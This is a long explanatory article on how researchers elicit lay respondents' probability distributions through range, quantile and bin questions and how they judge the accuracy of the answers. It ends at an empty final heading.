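# Eliciting lay people's probability distributions with range questions and bins, and how accurate the answers are

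## Subjective probability distributions and how their accuracy is tested

A subjective probability distribution gives the probability a person assigns to each possible value of an uncertain number. Economists collect these distributions to learn what households expect of prices, earnings or the stock market, and political scientists use them to study what citizens expect of an election. Most respondents are lay people, meaning they have no training in probability or in the subject of the question. Researchers have only a few minutes to question them, usually by telephone or on a web page, and little chance to explain anything.

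Take one respondent, Maria, and one number, the percentage by which prices will rise over the next twelve months. An interviewer asks for her best guess and she says 2%. A figure of 4% would not surprise her, though, and she remembers a year when prices jumped, so she does not rule out 7% either. If she had 100 chances to share out among the whole percentages, she might place them like this:

| Inflation over the next year | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
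|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances in 100 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Chances of this value or less | 10 | 40 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The bottom row is a running total, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution. It gives, for each value, the probability that the number will turn out to be that value or lower. The value at which the running total reaches a given probability is called a quantile ("fractile" in older texts). Maria's 0.9 quantile is 5%, because she gives 90 chances in 100 to inflation of 5% or less. Her 0.5 quantile, or median, is 3%, the point where the running total passes 50.

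Maria's answer of 2% was the mode, the single most likely value. Her mean, the sum of each value multiplied by its probability, is 3.2%. The mode, median and mean could each be called a "best guess", and they differ here because the distribution is skewed. Its tail stretches further towards high inflation than towards low, and the small probabilities in that tail pull the mean up. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1.6 percentage points, roughly how far from 3.2% she should expect inflation to land. It is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the mean, averaging the squares with Maria's probabilities as weights, and taking the square root.

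A best guess of 2% leaves out almost all of this. Maria gives 20 chances in 100 to inflation of 5% or more, but a neighbour who is certain of 2% would have given the interviewer the same answer. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, describes two experts who both put an unknown proportion at 0.5. One has a tall, narrow curve around that figure, while the other thinks almost any proportion between 0 and 1 is about as likely. A decision-maker could rely on the first estimate but would be unwise to rely on the second. Spread can also differ between groups. In *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* (2021), Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller asked Americans what share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win in 2020. Republicans expected about 52% and Democrats about 44%, but Republicans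 were also much less sure, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points compared with fewer than 5 for Democrats.

Dstl reviews psychological experiments, most of them from the 1960s, on how well people judge proportions, averages and spread. Shuford projected grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and asked viewers what share was red; the average answer was usually within 5% of the truth. People also judge the middle of a set of numbers well when the set is symmetric. When Peterson and Miller used a strongly skewed set, participants still estimated the median and mode reasonably well, but their estimates of the mean were too close to the median. People find spread harder to judge. They seem to judge it relative to the size of the numbers, so the same scatter looks smaller around a large mean than around a small one, and they struggle with the far tails, where few examples come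 to mind. All these participants had just seen the data, which Maria has not, but most practitioners still conclude that they should ask for chances and middle values and compute the mean and standard deviation from the answers, rather than asking for them directly.

### Ways of asking

To reconstruct Maria's table, a researcher can use a fixed-interval question, giving her a value and asking for its probability, such as "How likely is inflation of 4% or less?" She would answer 80%. With a quantile question, the researcher gives her a probability and asks for the value, such as "What rate is inflation equally likely to be above or below?" She would answer 3%. Each answer gives one point on the cumulative distribution, and a few points are often enough for fitting, which means choosing a mathematical curve that matches her answers.

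Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, classified the methods of their day this way and added a group in which the researcher fixes neither the value nor the probability and the person draws the whole distribution. Two related modern methods are the bins-and-balls task, in which the respondent places a set number of markers, often 100, in bins of possible values, and the bin question, which asks for a percentage in each bin. A range question asks for a best guess plus a lower and an upper value. It resembles a quantile question, but the researcher does not always tell the respondent how much probability the range should contain.

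Small differences in wording determine which number people give. In Dstl's script for finding the median, the interviewer asks the expert for the most likely proportion, to avoid confusing anyone with the technical term. Maria would reply 2%, which is her mode, and the interviewer would write it down as her median. This does no harm when a belief is symmetric, but when it is skewed, the whole fitted curve is centred in the wrong place. A survey of students in Madison, Wisconsin, in the 1990s was worded more carefully. Its opening screen explained the median as the amount of money that the student was equally likely to earn more than or less than.

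*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment on whether to fix a value and ask for its probability, or fix a probability and ask for the value. Participants did slightly but consistently better with fixed values. Their answers were a little more accurate and more often rose in the right order, they finished slightly faster, and most of them preferred this method.

### Where the practice came from

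The techniques developed within decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A group at the Stanford Research Institute in California built much of the early practice, which Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) described in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. A trained interviewer typically spent a whole session with one expert, such as a manager forecasting sales of a new machine. The favourite tool was the probability wheel, a disk with an orange and a blue sector of adjustable size. The interviewer asked whether the expert would rather bet that sales would exceed 1,000 units or that the spinning wheel would stop on orange, and adjusted the orange sector until the expert had no preference. The interviewer then took the orange share of the disk as the expert's probability, so the expert never had to name a number.

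Surveys of the public adopted probability questions separately and late. According to Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, economists had long distrusted what people say about themselves and preferred to observe what they do. By the early 1960s they had also seen evidence that vague questions about household finances predicted purchases poorly, and they concluded, much more broadly, that all data on expectations were suspect. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster proposed replacing the yes-or-no question "do you intend to buy a car?" with a scale running from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". The stated chances predicted actual purchases better than the yes-or-no answers did. Even so, economists did not begin to collect such data systematically for another quarter of a century.

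Manski argues for asking people about their beliefs partly because choices alone cannot show whether beliefs or preferences explain them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Many proposers offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offers for six hypothetical proposers, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six would offer exactly half, including two who care only about their own money. A researcher who sees only the offer therefore cannot tell whether a proposer values fairness or fears a refusal.

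He also argued for numbers over words, because "fairly likely" means different things to different people, whereas a percentage has the same scale for everyone, and a researcher can check a set of percentages against the rules of probability. In a small pilot before the American election of 2000, Manski put both kinds of question to fifty people in Evanston, Illinois. Ten said they would "probably" vote, and they then gave chances ranging from 40 to 100 percent. In practice, respondents answered percentage questions as readily as ordinary attitude questions and used the whole scale, mostly rounding to the nearest 5, although sceptics had predicted that the public would refuse such questions or answer only 0, 50 or 100.

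### Judging an answer when the belief is hidden

People's ability to answer these questions doesn't show that their answers are accurate, because there is no record of their private beliefs to check against. If Maria tells a survey that inflation has a 10% chance of reaching 5% or more, but privately believes the chance is closer to 20%, researchers can't look up the correct figure. She may also have no definite probabilities in mind. Manski's 2017 review of the subject includes work that questions whether people have well-defined probabilistic expectations.

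For the Trump question, Leemann and colleagues gave different respondents different question formats, and the standard deviation of the resulting distributions ranged from 5.4 points with one format to 17.9 with another. They judged the wide distributions implausible, given how American presidential elections usually turn out. That is a sensible standard for a forecast but a weaker one for a measurement of what respondents believe, because a respondent who pays no attention to politics may really be that unsure.

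Researchers have four yardsticks for getting round the problem, and each of them measures something a little different.

**Known-distribution tests.** Researchers can create the belief they then ask about. Leemann and colleagues drew 100 results of imaginary local elections from a distribution they chose, showed respondents each result for about half a second, and then asked about the results using one of five question formats, assigned at random. The formats differed considerably in how closely the answers matched the chosen distribution. Because all groups saw draws from the same distribution, these differences must come from the questions, and no other test isolates the effect of the question as cleanly. The size of any one group's error is harder to interpret, because errors may arise when people see, remember or report the results. The test also assumes that people have no prior views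 about the imaginary elections. Finally, people may find it easier to report a belief they formed a minute ago from 100 numbers than one they formed over years of shopping and half-heard news.

Testing an answer's accuracy requires a measure of its distance from the true distribution set by the researchers. Suppose there are three bins, for a low, middle and high result, and the true probabilities are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A respondent reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). If the bins are numbered 1, 2 and 3, both distributions have a mean of 2, so comparing only the means would show no error. But the respondent is too confident, because the reported distribution has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the true one has a standard deviation of 0.63.

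The absolute difference catches this. Subtract bin by bin, ignore the signs and add:

|0.2 − 0.1| + |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.4

Half of that sum, 0.2, is the share of probability in the wrong bins. A respondent who distributed 100 balls would have to move 20 to correct the report.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares ratios instead. For each bin, take the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the reported one, weight it by the true probability, and add:

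0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.105

The divergence is zero only when report and truth agree in every bin, and it grows quickly when the report gives very little probability to something that happens fairly often. If a respondent put all 100 balls in the middle bin, the absolute difference would be large, at 0.8, but the divergence would be infinite, because the report treats as impossible two results that together occur 40% of the time. The divergence also depends on direction, and measured from report to truth it is about 0.092 for the earlier pair of distributions. Neither measure accounts for the distance between bins. Ten balls misplaced in a neighbouring bin can count for as much as ten misplaced at the far end of the scale, which is a weakness when the bins are inflation rates.

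One way to test beliefs that people already hold is to compare them with the facts once those are known. A single 80% range that misses the true value doesn't show that the person was overconfident, since one in five such ranges should miss. Over many questions, the share of ranges that contain the true value, called the coverage, should be about 80%. It is usually well below that, a failing known as overprecision. Similarly, about a fifth of the events to which someone gives a 20% chance should happen. Staël von Holstein and Matheson drew a typical curve in which such events happen about 35% of the time. They advised against quietly using such a curve to correct experts' answers, because the experts would object, and trained the experts instead.

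Survey respondents often answer only once, so researchers test accuracy by pooling answers across people. Manski describes how Jeff Dominitz went back to survey respondents a year after they had stated their expectations of their own weekly earnings. If the stated distributions were right, a tenth of the respondents should have earned no more than their own 0.1 quantile, half no more than their median, and so on. The results matched reasonably well, but people had been somewhat too optimistic and too sure of themselves. The method works only when outcomes are independent across people. If ten thousand respondents each give a range for next year's inflation, there will still be only one inflation rate, and a single oil shock may determine whether most of the ranges contain it.

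A cruder test compares a group's average stated chance of an event with how often the event occurs. In the American survey that Manski ran with Dominitz in 1994, people put their average chance of being without health insurance a year later at 15 or 16%, and 13 to 15% of the next year's sample were without it. For burglary they said 16 or 17%, against an actual rate of 3 to 5%. Teenagers in another survey gave themselves, on average, a 20% chance of dying before the age of 20, when the historical rate was 0.4%. The comparison cannot show whether those teenagers were frightened or bad at using a percentage scale for rare events.

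Coverage also doesn't measure how informative the ranges are. Someone who answers "between minus a million and plus a million" to eight questions out of ten, and gives obviously wrong ranges for the other two, would achieve a perfect 80%.

A distribution can be checked against the person's other answers or choices, without knowing the outcome. The manual by Staël von Holstein and Matheson includes a specimen interview with a sales manager who first gives a 10% chance that sales will exceed 3,000 units. Later, using the probability wheel, he gives only a 5% chance that they will exceed 2,500. These answers are inconsistent, because any sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500. The interviewer trusts the wheel, reasoning that early answers about odds tend to overstate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the manager agrees when shown the inconsistency. Surveys can do the same on a smaller scale,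 for example by showing people their own quartiles and asking whether the four intervals seem equally likely.

Consistency is desirable, but a respondent can be perfectly coherent and still far from the truth, or can make later answers fit earlier ones out of politeness. Comparing answers with choices is a tougher test because choices have something at stake. People's stated chances of buying a car passed this test when Juster followed up on their actual purchases. But choices reflect preferences as well as beliefs, as the ultimatum game shows, so a mismatch between what people say and what they do need not mean that they misreported their probabilities.

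**Scoring against the outcome.** Finally, the researcher can award points once the outcome is known. Under a proper scoring rule, people maximize the points they expect to earn by reporting exactly what they believe. One such rule awards the natural logarithm of the probability that the person placed on the bin containing the outcome. Someone who believes (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) expects to earn −0.950 points by reporting it honestly and −1.055 by reporting (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) instead. The difference is 0.105, the same figure as before, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of points lost under this rule by reporting something other than the true distribution.

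On any single question, however, luck matters more than this difference. The middle bin comes up six times in ten, and when it does, the overconfident report scores −0.22 and the honest one −0.51. The honest report comes out ahead only over a long run of questions. Experimenters commonly pay people according to such scoring rules to make truthful reporting "uniquely optimal", as *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) describes the aim. But when the question concerns the person's own decision, the payment for the belief can change that decision.

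A score also cannot separate how much a person knows, how honestly they report, and how well their numbers express their judgement, as Staël von Holstein and Matheson pointed out. The sales manager in their specimen interview wants his project approved and also wants to beat his forecast, and they doubted that a few points from a scoring rule would outweigh such pressures. With lay people, the larger worry is lack of knowledge. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of ways to reward answers that nobody can check, notes six times that participants in a study did barely better than random guessing. When respondents know that little about the outcome, they will score much the same on a careful question as on a careless one.

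## Asking for a best guess and a range

A researcher who wants more than Maria's best guess can also ask for a number below it and a number above it. Maria might say "2%, and somewhere between 1% and 5%". The question needs no explanation and works as well over the telephone as on a web page. To turn her three numbers into a distribution, the researcher must also know how likely she thinks inflation is to stay inside the range. The formats in use differ mainly in whether the researcher or the respondent supplies that probability.

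### A range with a stated confidence

The researcher can state the probability in the question, as in "Give a range that you are 80% sure will contain next year's inflation rate." The respondent then has to understand that an 80% range should miss one time in five, so a range that could never miss is too wide. She also has to decide how to split the remaining 20% between the two sides, which the question doesn't specify. Researchers normally assume 10% on each side, which makes the ends of the range her 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles.

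In her table of chances, the range from 1% to 4% holds exactly 80 of the 100 chances, and so does the range from 2% to 5%, so she could truthfully give either. A researcher who centres a normal curve (the symmetric bell shape) on her range would put her mean at 2.5% after the first answer and 3.5% after the second, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points either way. The mean in her table is 3.2%, and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. Asking for each end separately ("What rate is so low that you see only a 1 in 10 chance of anything lower?") removes the ambiguity, but the question sounds much stranger on the telephone.

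Respondents also have to take the percentage into account. Under a normal curve, a 90% range is about 28% wider than an 80% range. If Maria gives the same range for both percentages, the estimate of her standard deviation will be 22% lower when the researcher asks for a 90% range than when the researcher asks for an 80% range.

### Lowest, most likely and highest

Many surveys ask for the lowest, most likely and highest values without mentioning percentages. This is easier to understand, but each respondent has to decide how unlikely a value must be before leaving it out of the range. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, asked Americans by telephone for the lowest and highest amounts their household income "could possibly be" over the next year. They used the midpoint of the two answers to pick four neighbouring thresholds from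 a fixed list that ran from $5,000 to $150,000, and did not treat the answers themselves as true minimums and maximums. The interviewer then asked for the percent chance that income would fall below each threshold, and pointed out any answer that was smaller than an earlier one.

Asking for the range first was also meant to avoid suggesting figures to respondents. If the interviewer began by asking about $15,000, someone who expects at least $30,000 might take that as a reasonable figure and give it more probability than they otherwise would.

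Some evidence suggests that respondents don't mean "lowest" and "highest" literally either. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) asked online participants in Canada and the United States questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Participants gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best response, then rated their confidence that the range contained the true value. Average confidence was only 73 to 76%, so treating the ranges as absolute limits would have left out about a quarter of the probability. The figure may partly reflect the confidence scale, which ran from 50 to 100% and had its midpoint at 75%.

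The instructions for this format are long. Mandel and colleagues walked participants through four pages with the example question of what share of stuffed animals are teddy bears. Participants read that they had probably seen some teddy bears, so 0% was not plausible, and were asked whether the share could be as low as 20%. They also read that confidence below 50% would mean the truth was more likely to be outside their range than in it, so they should widen the range, and that 100% confidence meant being willing to bet their house or job. They then answered two true-or-false questions, including one on whether the lowest estimate should be lower than the highest.

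In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, only about 75% of the sets of answers were complete and in the right order, with the best response between the lowest and highest values. The share rose to 89% in a third experiment, which added reminders to the page and used a stricter attention check. The reminders may explain little of this rise, because 286 of the 545 participants failed the check and were excluded. People who gave disordered answers also scored lower on a short reasoning test. Researchers usually drop these people, which leaves a sample that is better at reasoning than the public they set out to study. In the first experiment, this removed 120 of 299 participants.

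When respondents state different confidence levels, the researcher needs to bring their ranges to a common one. Mandel and colleagues used a simple rule. If B is the best guess, L and U the ends of the range, C the stated confidence and S the confidence wanted, then

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a commuter expects a journey of 20 minutes and is 60% confident that it will take between 15 and 35. Multiplying each endpoint's distance from 20 by 80/60 gives an 80% range of 13.3 to 40 minutes. This is right if every value in the range is equally likely, but if beliefs follow a normal curve, the range should widen by 52% rather than 33%. The two methods differ by only about 5% at the average confidence these participants gave, but by more when a respondent has said 50% and the researcher wants 95%.

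*An Empirical Analysis of Earnings And Employment Risk* (Guiso, Jappelli and Pistaferri, 1998) describes a shorter way to learn how people spread probability within the range. In a Bank of Italy household survey, people gave the minimum and maximum they expected to earn if they had a job in the next twelve months. The interviewer worked out the midpoint and asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, of earning less than that. An answer of 70 puts most of the probability in the lower half of the range. The question is easy to answer backwards because 0 meant being certain to earn more, which may be why interviewers also showed a card with both ends labelled. Only 8% of those eligible left any of the questions unanswered.

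### Three quartiles and a check

Quartiles split a distribution into four parts of equal probability. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2020) printed the exact wording they used for the imaginary elections described above. They first asked respondents for the median, which they defined in one sentence. They then wrote "Imagine you were told that the actual result was below your median value" and asked for a new value that split the lower part into two equally likely pieces. A third question did the same for the upper part. Last, respondents saw the four intervals their answers produced and could change their answers if the intervals did not seem equally likely.

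The commuter might answer 22 minutes, then 18, then 28. The four intervals are under 18, 18 to 22, 22 to 28, and over 28, and each should have a 25% chance.

This is hard for people without training. They must understand the median, then twice suppose that something has happened and reason from that supposition. Some give answers that are clearly wrong, such as an upper quartile below the median. Leemann and colleagues had to leave people out of their individual estimates when no distribution could fit their answers, for example a lower quartile of 50% and a median of 45%. Someone who answers this way may have taken the second question as a request for another guess. The check screen can catch a misunderstanding, but it relies on the same idea of equal chances that caused the trouble, and a respondent in a hurry can simply agree. Leemann and colleagues also suspect that people with symmetric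 beliefs can check their own answers by seeing whether the two quartiles are equally far from the median, which doesn't work for skewed beliefs.

The format works better on a screen than by telephone. Dominitz and Manski had successfully collected medians from students at a computer, but after pretests for their telephone survey they dropped quantile questions and asked for the chances of fixed amounts instead. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free web page designed for experts, lets users answer visually. The user sets limits that the number is sure to fall within, drags a boundary between a green and a blue section until both seem equally likely, and then divides each section in the same way.

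### Manski's five questions

In a 2009 book, Manski proposed a sequence in which respondents choose their own range and then state how much probability lies outside it. For the imaginary elections Leemann and colleagues worded it roughly as follows:

1. What is the most likely vote share of party A?
2. What is the lower bound of the likely range?
3. What is the upper bound?
4. What is the probability of a vote share below your lower bound?
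5. What is the probability of a vote share above your upper bound?

The last two questions contain the respondent's own numbers. A person who answered 50, 42 and 58 would next be asked for the chance that the result is below 42% and the chance that it is above 58%.

The phrase "likely range" can be vague because respondents also state the probability on each side of their range. A cautious respondent can give a wide range with 2% on each side and a bolder one a narrow range with 20% on each side, and both may hold the same belief. The sequence also shows how the remaining probability divides between the two sides, which a plain 80% range cannot do. Respondents only need to understand percentages, while the quartile questions require them to understand the median. Still, someone who reads question 4 as asking for the chance of landing *inside* the range might answer 80% to both questions 4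 and 5, which adds up to more than 100%. Others may answer 0% to both, which turns the likely range into a hard minimum and maximum.

Leemann and colleagues asked for the most likely value, the mode, but treated the answer as the mean when they estimated the distribution. This hardly matters for their elections, where the more concentrated skewed distribution had a mode of 67.0% and a mean of 66.7%. It would matter for Maria, whose distribution has a mode of 2% and a mean of 3.2%. Asking "what do you expect on average?" would not reliably fix this, because respondents may well give the most likely value anyway. It is safer to ask for the most likely value and treat it as the mode when fitting the distribution.

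### A slider that sets the curve

Respondents can shape a probability curve on a screen without hearing the word "probability". In an experiment with 4,800 people, Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, asked what percentage of residents of American assisted-living centres have dementia. Participants first typed a best estimate, then saw a slider with handles at 0 and 100%. They were told to leave the handles there if the estimate was a pure guess, and otherwise to pull them in until the width matched their uncertainty. When a participant moved one handle, the computer moved the other. A sentence above the slider described the result, for example that the share is probably close to 23% and almost certainly between 15% and 33%.

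The slider uses a beta distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. One can think of α − 1 as the number of residents with dementia in an imaginary sample and β − 1 as the number without it. For example, a belief equivalent to having met ten residents, one of them with dementia, has α = 2 and β = 10. The typed estimate sets the mode, the peak of the curve, which is (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), or 10% in this example. Dragging a handle changes the size of the imaginary sample, and the computer moves the other handle so that the two always enclose 95% of the probability. The estimate of 23% with a range of 15% to 33% corresponds to a sample of about 80 residents, 19 of them with dementia.

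This arrangement prevents answers that are out of order, and respondents don't need to know what 95% means. But they can only express beliefs that fit a beta curve. Someone who thinks the figure is most likely 23%, can't be much lower, but might well be 60% will see the lower handle move down whenever they pull the upper one up.

*A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019), a forerunner of this method, treats the best estimate as the example that comes most readily to the respondent's mind and the interval as a rough idea of the whole distribution around it. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) describes a related tool with one slider for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Participants saw the curve change as they moved the sliders, so they didn't have to judge spread as a number, which people find difficult. However, they first had to watch a five-minute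 video, which a commercial survey could rarely include.

### From a few numbers to a curve

Except with the sliders, the researcher still has to choose a curve after the interview. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance to an income below $30,000, 40% below $35,000, 70% below $40,000 and 95% below $50,000. The researcher picks a family of curves, and a computer adjusts the curve within that family to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the respondent's answers and the probabilities it gives for incomes below the four thresholds. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) reports that practice has largely settled on this method.

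**Triangular curves** need a minimum a, a maximum b and a mode c. The curve rises in a straight line from a to c and falls in a straight line to b. Its mean and variance are

mean = (a + b + c)/3

variance = (a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc)/18

and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The curve can lean to either side, but the researcher has to believe that values beyond a and b are impossible. Guiso and colleagues fitted a version with only the midpoint and its probability, on the grounds that earnings far from the middle should receive less weight. They also tried spreading the probability evenly over each half of the range. For someone who gives a 50% chance to either half, the even spread has a standard deviation about 41% larger than the triangle, yet they report very similar results with both. That is reassuring for comparisons between people, because a factor that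 inflates everyone's uncertainty about equally will not change who is more uncertain than whom. It offers no comfort to a reader who wants to know how uncertain Italians were.

**Normal curves** have a mean and a standard deviation, and both can be calculated from a range with a known confidence level. The mean is the middle of the range. The standard deviation is half the width divided by 1.28 for an 80% range, 1.64 for a 90% range and 0.67 for a 50% range. The curve is symmetric and has no upper or lower limit, so it can give some probability to negative prices or to vote shares above 100%. It reflects the best guess only if that guess is in the middle of the range.

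**Beta curves** stay between 0 and 1, or between any two limits if the researcher rescales them, and they can be skewed. *bayprior* (2026), a software package for medical statisticians, includes an example in which an expert gives a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for the share of patients who respond to a treatment. The curve's parameters, α and β, add up to 0.35 × 0.65/0.10² − 1 = 21.75. Splitting this sum in the proportions 0.35 and 0.65 gives α = 7.61 and β = 14.14. This curve has 95% of its probability between 0.17 and 0.56.

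A two-parameter curve usually fits two answers perfectly even if its shape is wrong, but a third answer can show that the shape is wrong. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that collected three points on each respondent's distribution over future years. Earlier work had used gamma curves, which have two parameters and often miss at least one of three points. The researchers instead used the metalog, a much more flexible family, and tried other families if that failed. A closer fit is not always better, because a flexible curve fits careless answers as closely as careful ones.

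Fitting a curve can also make respondents look more certain than they are. A respondent who gives 0%, 0%, 80% and 100% for the four income thresholds above is sure that her income will be between $35,000 and $50,000 and thinks it will probably be under $40,000. But the best-fitting lognormal, the type of curve that Dominitz and Manski used, shrinks to a single point at $40,000. The fitted curve shrank to a single point for 85 of their 437 respondents, so about a fifth of the sample appears to have been certain of next year's income.

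A different distortion can arise when a researcher fits one curve to a whole group, as Leemann and colleagues did for their main results. Suppose one commuter is nearly sure of 15 minutes and another is nearly sure of 35. Averaging their answers to quartile questions gives a narrow curve around 25, while averaging their probabilities for fixed intervals gives a wide curve that covers both 15 and 35. The narrow curve has roughly the typical person's spread, but the wide one also includes the disagreement between people. When answers are pooled, some of the difference in width between formats may therefore come from the fitting rather than from how well people answered.

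None of these curves will reveal a belief with two peaks. Suppose there may be a rail strike tomorrow. The commuter's journey takes about 15 minutes without a strike and about 35 with one, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her range is 15 to 35, and a normal curve fitted to it peaks at 25 minutes, which she considers almost impossible. Infinitely many distributions have the same lower and upper values, some with one peak and some with two, so the fitted shape depends on the researcher's choice of curve. A beta curve can have peaks at both ends of its scale but never two in the interior, and the interface in *Belief Bias Identification* blocked two-peaked shapes for simplicity. Manski's five questions don't help either, because none of them covers the middle of the range. To detect the dip, the researcher has to ask how likely a journey of 20 to 30 minutes is.

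### What a commuter means by "between 15 and 35"

Go back to the commuter without the strike, who says that tomorrow's journey will take 20 minutes, between 15 and 35. If 15 and 35 are the minimum and maximum, the triangular formulas give a mean of 70/3 = 23.3 minutes and a variance of

(225 + 1,225 + 400 − 525 − 300 − 700)/18 = 325/18 ≈ 18.1

so the standard deviation is about 4.2 minutes. If she meant a range with a certain confidence, and the researcher centres a normal curve on it, the results are quite different. The last column gives the chance that the journey takes more than half an hour, which is what she would want to know if she had a train to catch.

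| What "15 to 35" means | Curve | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | Triangular | 23.3 | 4.2 | 8% |
| 90% range | Normal | 25 | 6.1 | 21% |
| 80% range | Normal | 25 | 7.8 | 26% |
| 50% range | Normal | 25 | 14.8 | 37% |

The largest standard deviation is three and a half times the smallest, even though every row uses the same answer from her. If her range is treated as a 50% interval, the normal curve also gives her a nearly 5% chance of arriving before she leaves, a sign that it is a poor choice for a range that wide.

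The choice of curve matters even when the meaning of the range is clear. If we again read her range as an 80% interval, but treat her 20 minutes as the median and fit a shifted lognormal curve through all three numbers, the standard deviation rises from 7.8 to 11.3 minutes because this skewed curve has a long tail of very slow journeys. Yet the chance of a journey longer than 30 minutes falls from 26% to 16%.

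A commuter asked "How long does your journey take?" could easily be reporting her quickest and slowest trips of the past month rather than her uncertainty about tomorrow's. *Capturing Richer Information* (Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell, 2020) distinguishes a range that expresses doubt about one value, such as the total of two dice about to be thrown, from a range that consists of many values, such as the numbers on the faces of a die. People in the study gave ranges that were too narrow when expressing doubt, but judged real spreads well. For twenty journeys that vary along a normal curve, the gap between the quickest and the slowest averages about 3.7 standard deviations, which would put the commuter's standard deviation at 5.4 minutes.

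Answers to Manski's last two questions would resolve most of this ambiguity. If the respondent gives a 5% chance to less than 15 minutes and a 10% chance to more than 35, a normal curve through those two points has a standard deviation of 6.8 minutes. If she gives 25% to each, the standard deviation is 14.8 minutes.

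## Why stated ranges are usually too narrow, and what widens them

In the classic experiment on ranges, people are asked for facts such as the year of Mozart's birth or the weight of a Boeing 787, and for each they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Someone who knows almost nothing can still get nine ranges out of ten right by making them wide, so the experiment tests how well people judge their own ignorance. They judge it badly, and their 90% ranges contain the truth as little as half the time, according to *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023).

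Ranges meant to cover the middle half of the distribution are also too narrow. In the late 1960s, Alpert and Raiffa asked their subjects for quartiles. Half of the true values should have fallen between the lower and upper quartiles, but only about a third did. Alpert and Raiffa's advice to their subjects was "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"

People still give ranges that are too narrow when the question doesn't specify a confidence level. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, showed 31 students displays of 100 to 300 circles and asked for the minimum and maximum number there could be. Fewer than 30% of the ranges contained the true number, although the students said afterwards that they were about 75% sure of them.

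Overprecision also appears when nobody asks for a range. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, people estimated a quantity when the penalties for guessing too high and too low differed. Anyone unsure of an estimate should shift it towards the error with the smaller penalty, but the participants shifted theirs less than their actual knowledge warranted.

### The same range at any confidence level

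Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments on what people mean by a confidence level. People gave ranges of about the same width whether they were asked for high or low confidence, and whether the level was given in numbers or words. When asked how likely their own 90% ranges were to contain the answer, they sometimes said 50% or less, and the share of ranges that did contain it was even lower.

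The size of the error therefore depends on the confidence level the researcher asks for. Suppose Maria would answer "between 1% and 5%" whatever the level, and ranges like hers contain the truth 45% of the time. She would be overconfident by 5 percentage points if asked for a 50% range and by 45 points if asked for a 90% range. Teigen and Jørgensen found much less overconfidence with 50% ranges, and also with ranges that had no assigned level. In a survey, it is therefore safer to ask respondents for a range and then how sure they are of it than to ask for a range at a set confidence level.

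People gave wider ranges when the wording made them exclude values. Teigen and Jørgensen asked for "improbable" upper and lower values in one experiment and used separate "more than" and "less than" questions in another.

### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman proposed the oldest explanation, which is that people start at their best guess, move outwards, and stop at the first value that seems a possible limit. A respondent who thinks any maximum between 30 and 50 is reasonable would therefore answer 30. If this is right, asking for the best guess first should make ranges even narrower. Welsh and Begg review some studies that found this effect and others that didn't. In their own circle experiment, students did about equally badly whether or not they gave a best guess first.

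People may also recall a few examples and treat them as the whole set. Suppose someone remembers four journeys and gives the shortest and longest as the range. The next journey is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the five. It falls outside the range if it ranks first or last, so the chance that it falls inside is 3/5, or 60%. With n remembered examples the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the person would need 19 examples to reach 90%. Hardly anyone can recall 19 comparable cases during a survey.

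People may also prefer a narrow range because it is more useful. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author give the example of the population of the United Kingdom. "Between 60 and 80 million" is more useful to a listener than "between 1 million and 1 billion", even though only the second is certain to be right. Yaniv and Foster made a similar argument in 1995. This explanation fits Teigen and Jørgensen's finding well, since people who narrow a range to be helpful should admit, when asked, that they aren't very sure of it. It does less to explain the experiment on costly mistakes, where a cautious adjustment would not have made anyone's answer less informative to a listener.

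The remaining explanation, which the memory account implies, is that producing a range is harder than judging one. Someone who remembers four journeys can judge the range "15 to 35 minutes" by counting how many of the four fall inside it. That share will often be wrong, but it is right on average. If the same person instead produces a 90% range from the shortest and longest of the four journeys, it will on average be too narrow.

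### Judging a range instead of producing one

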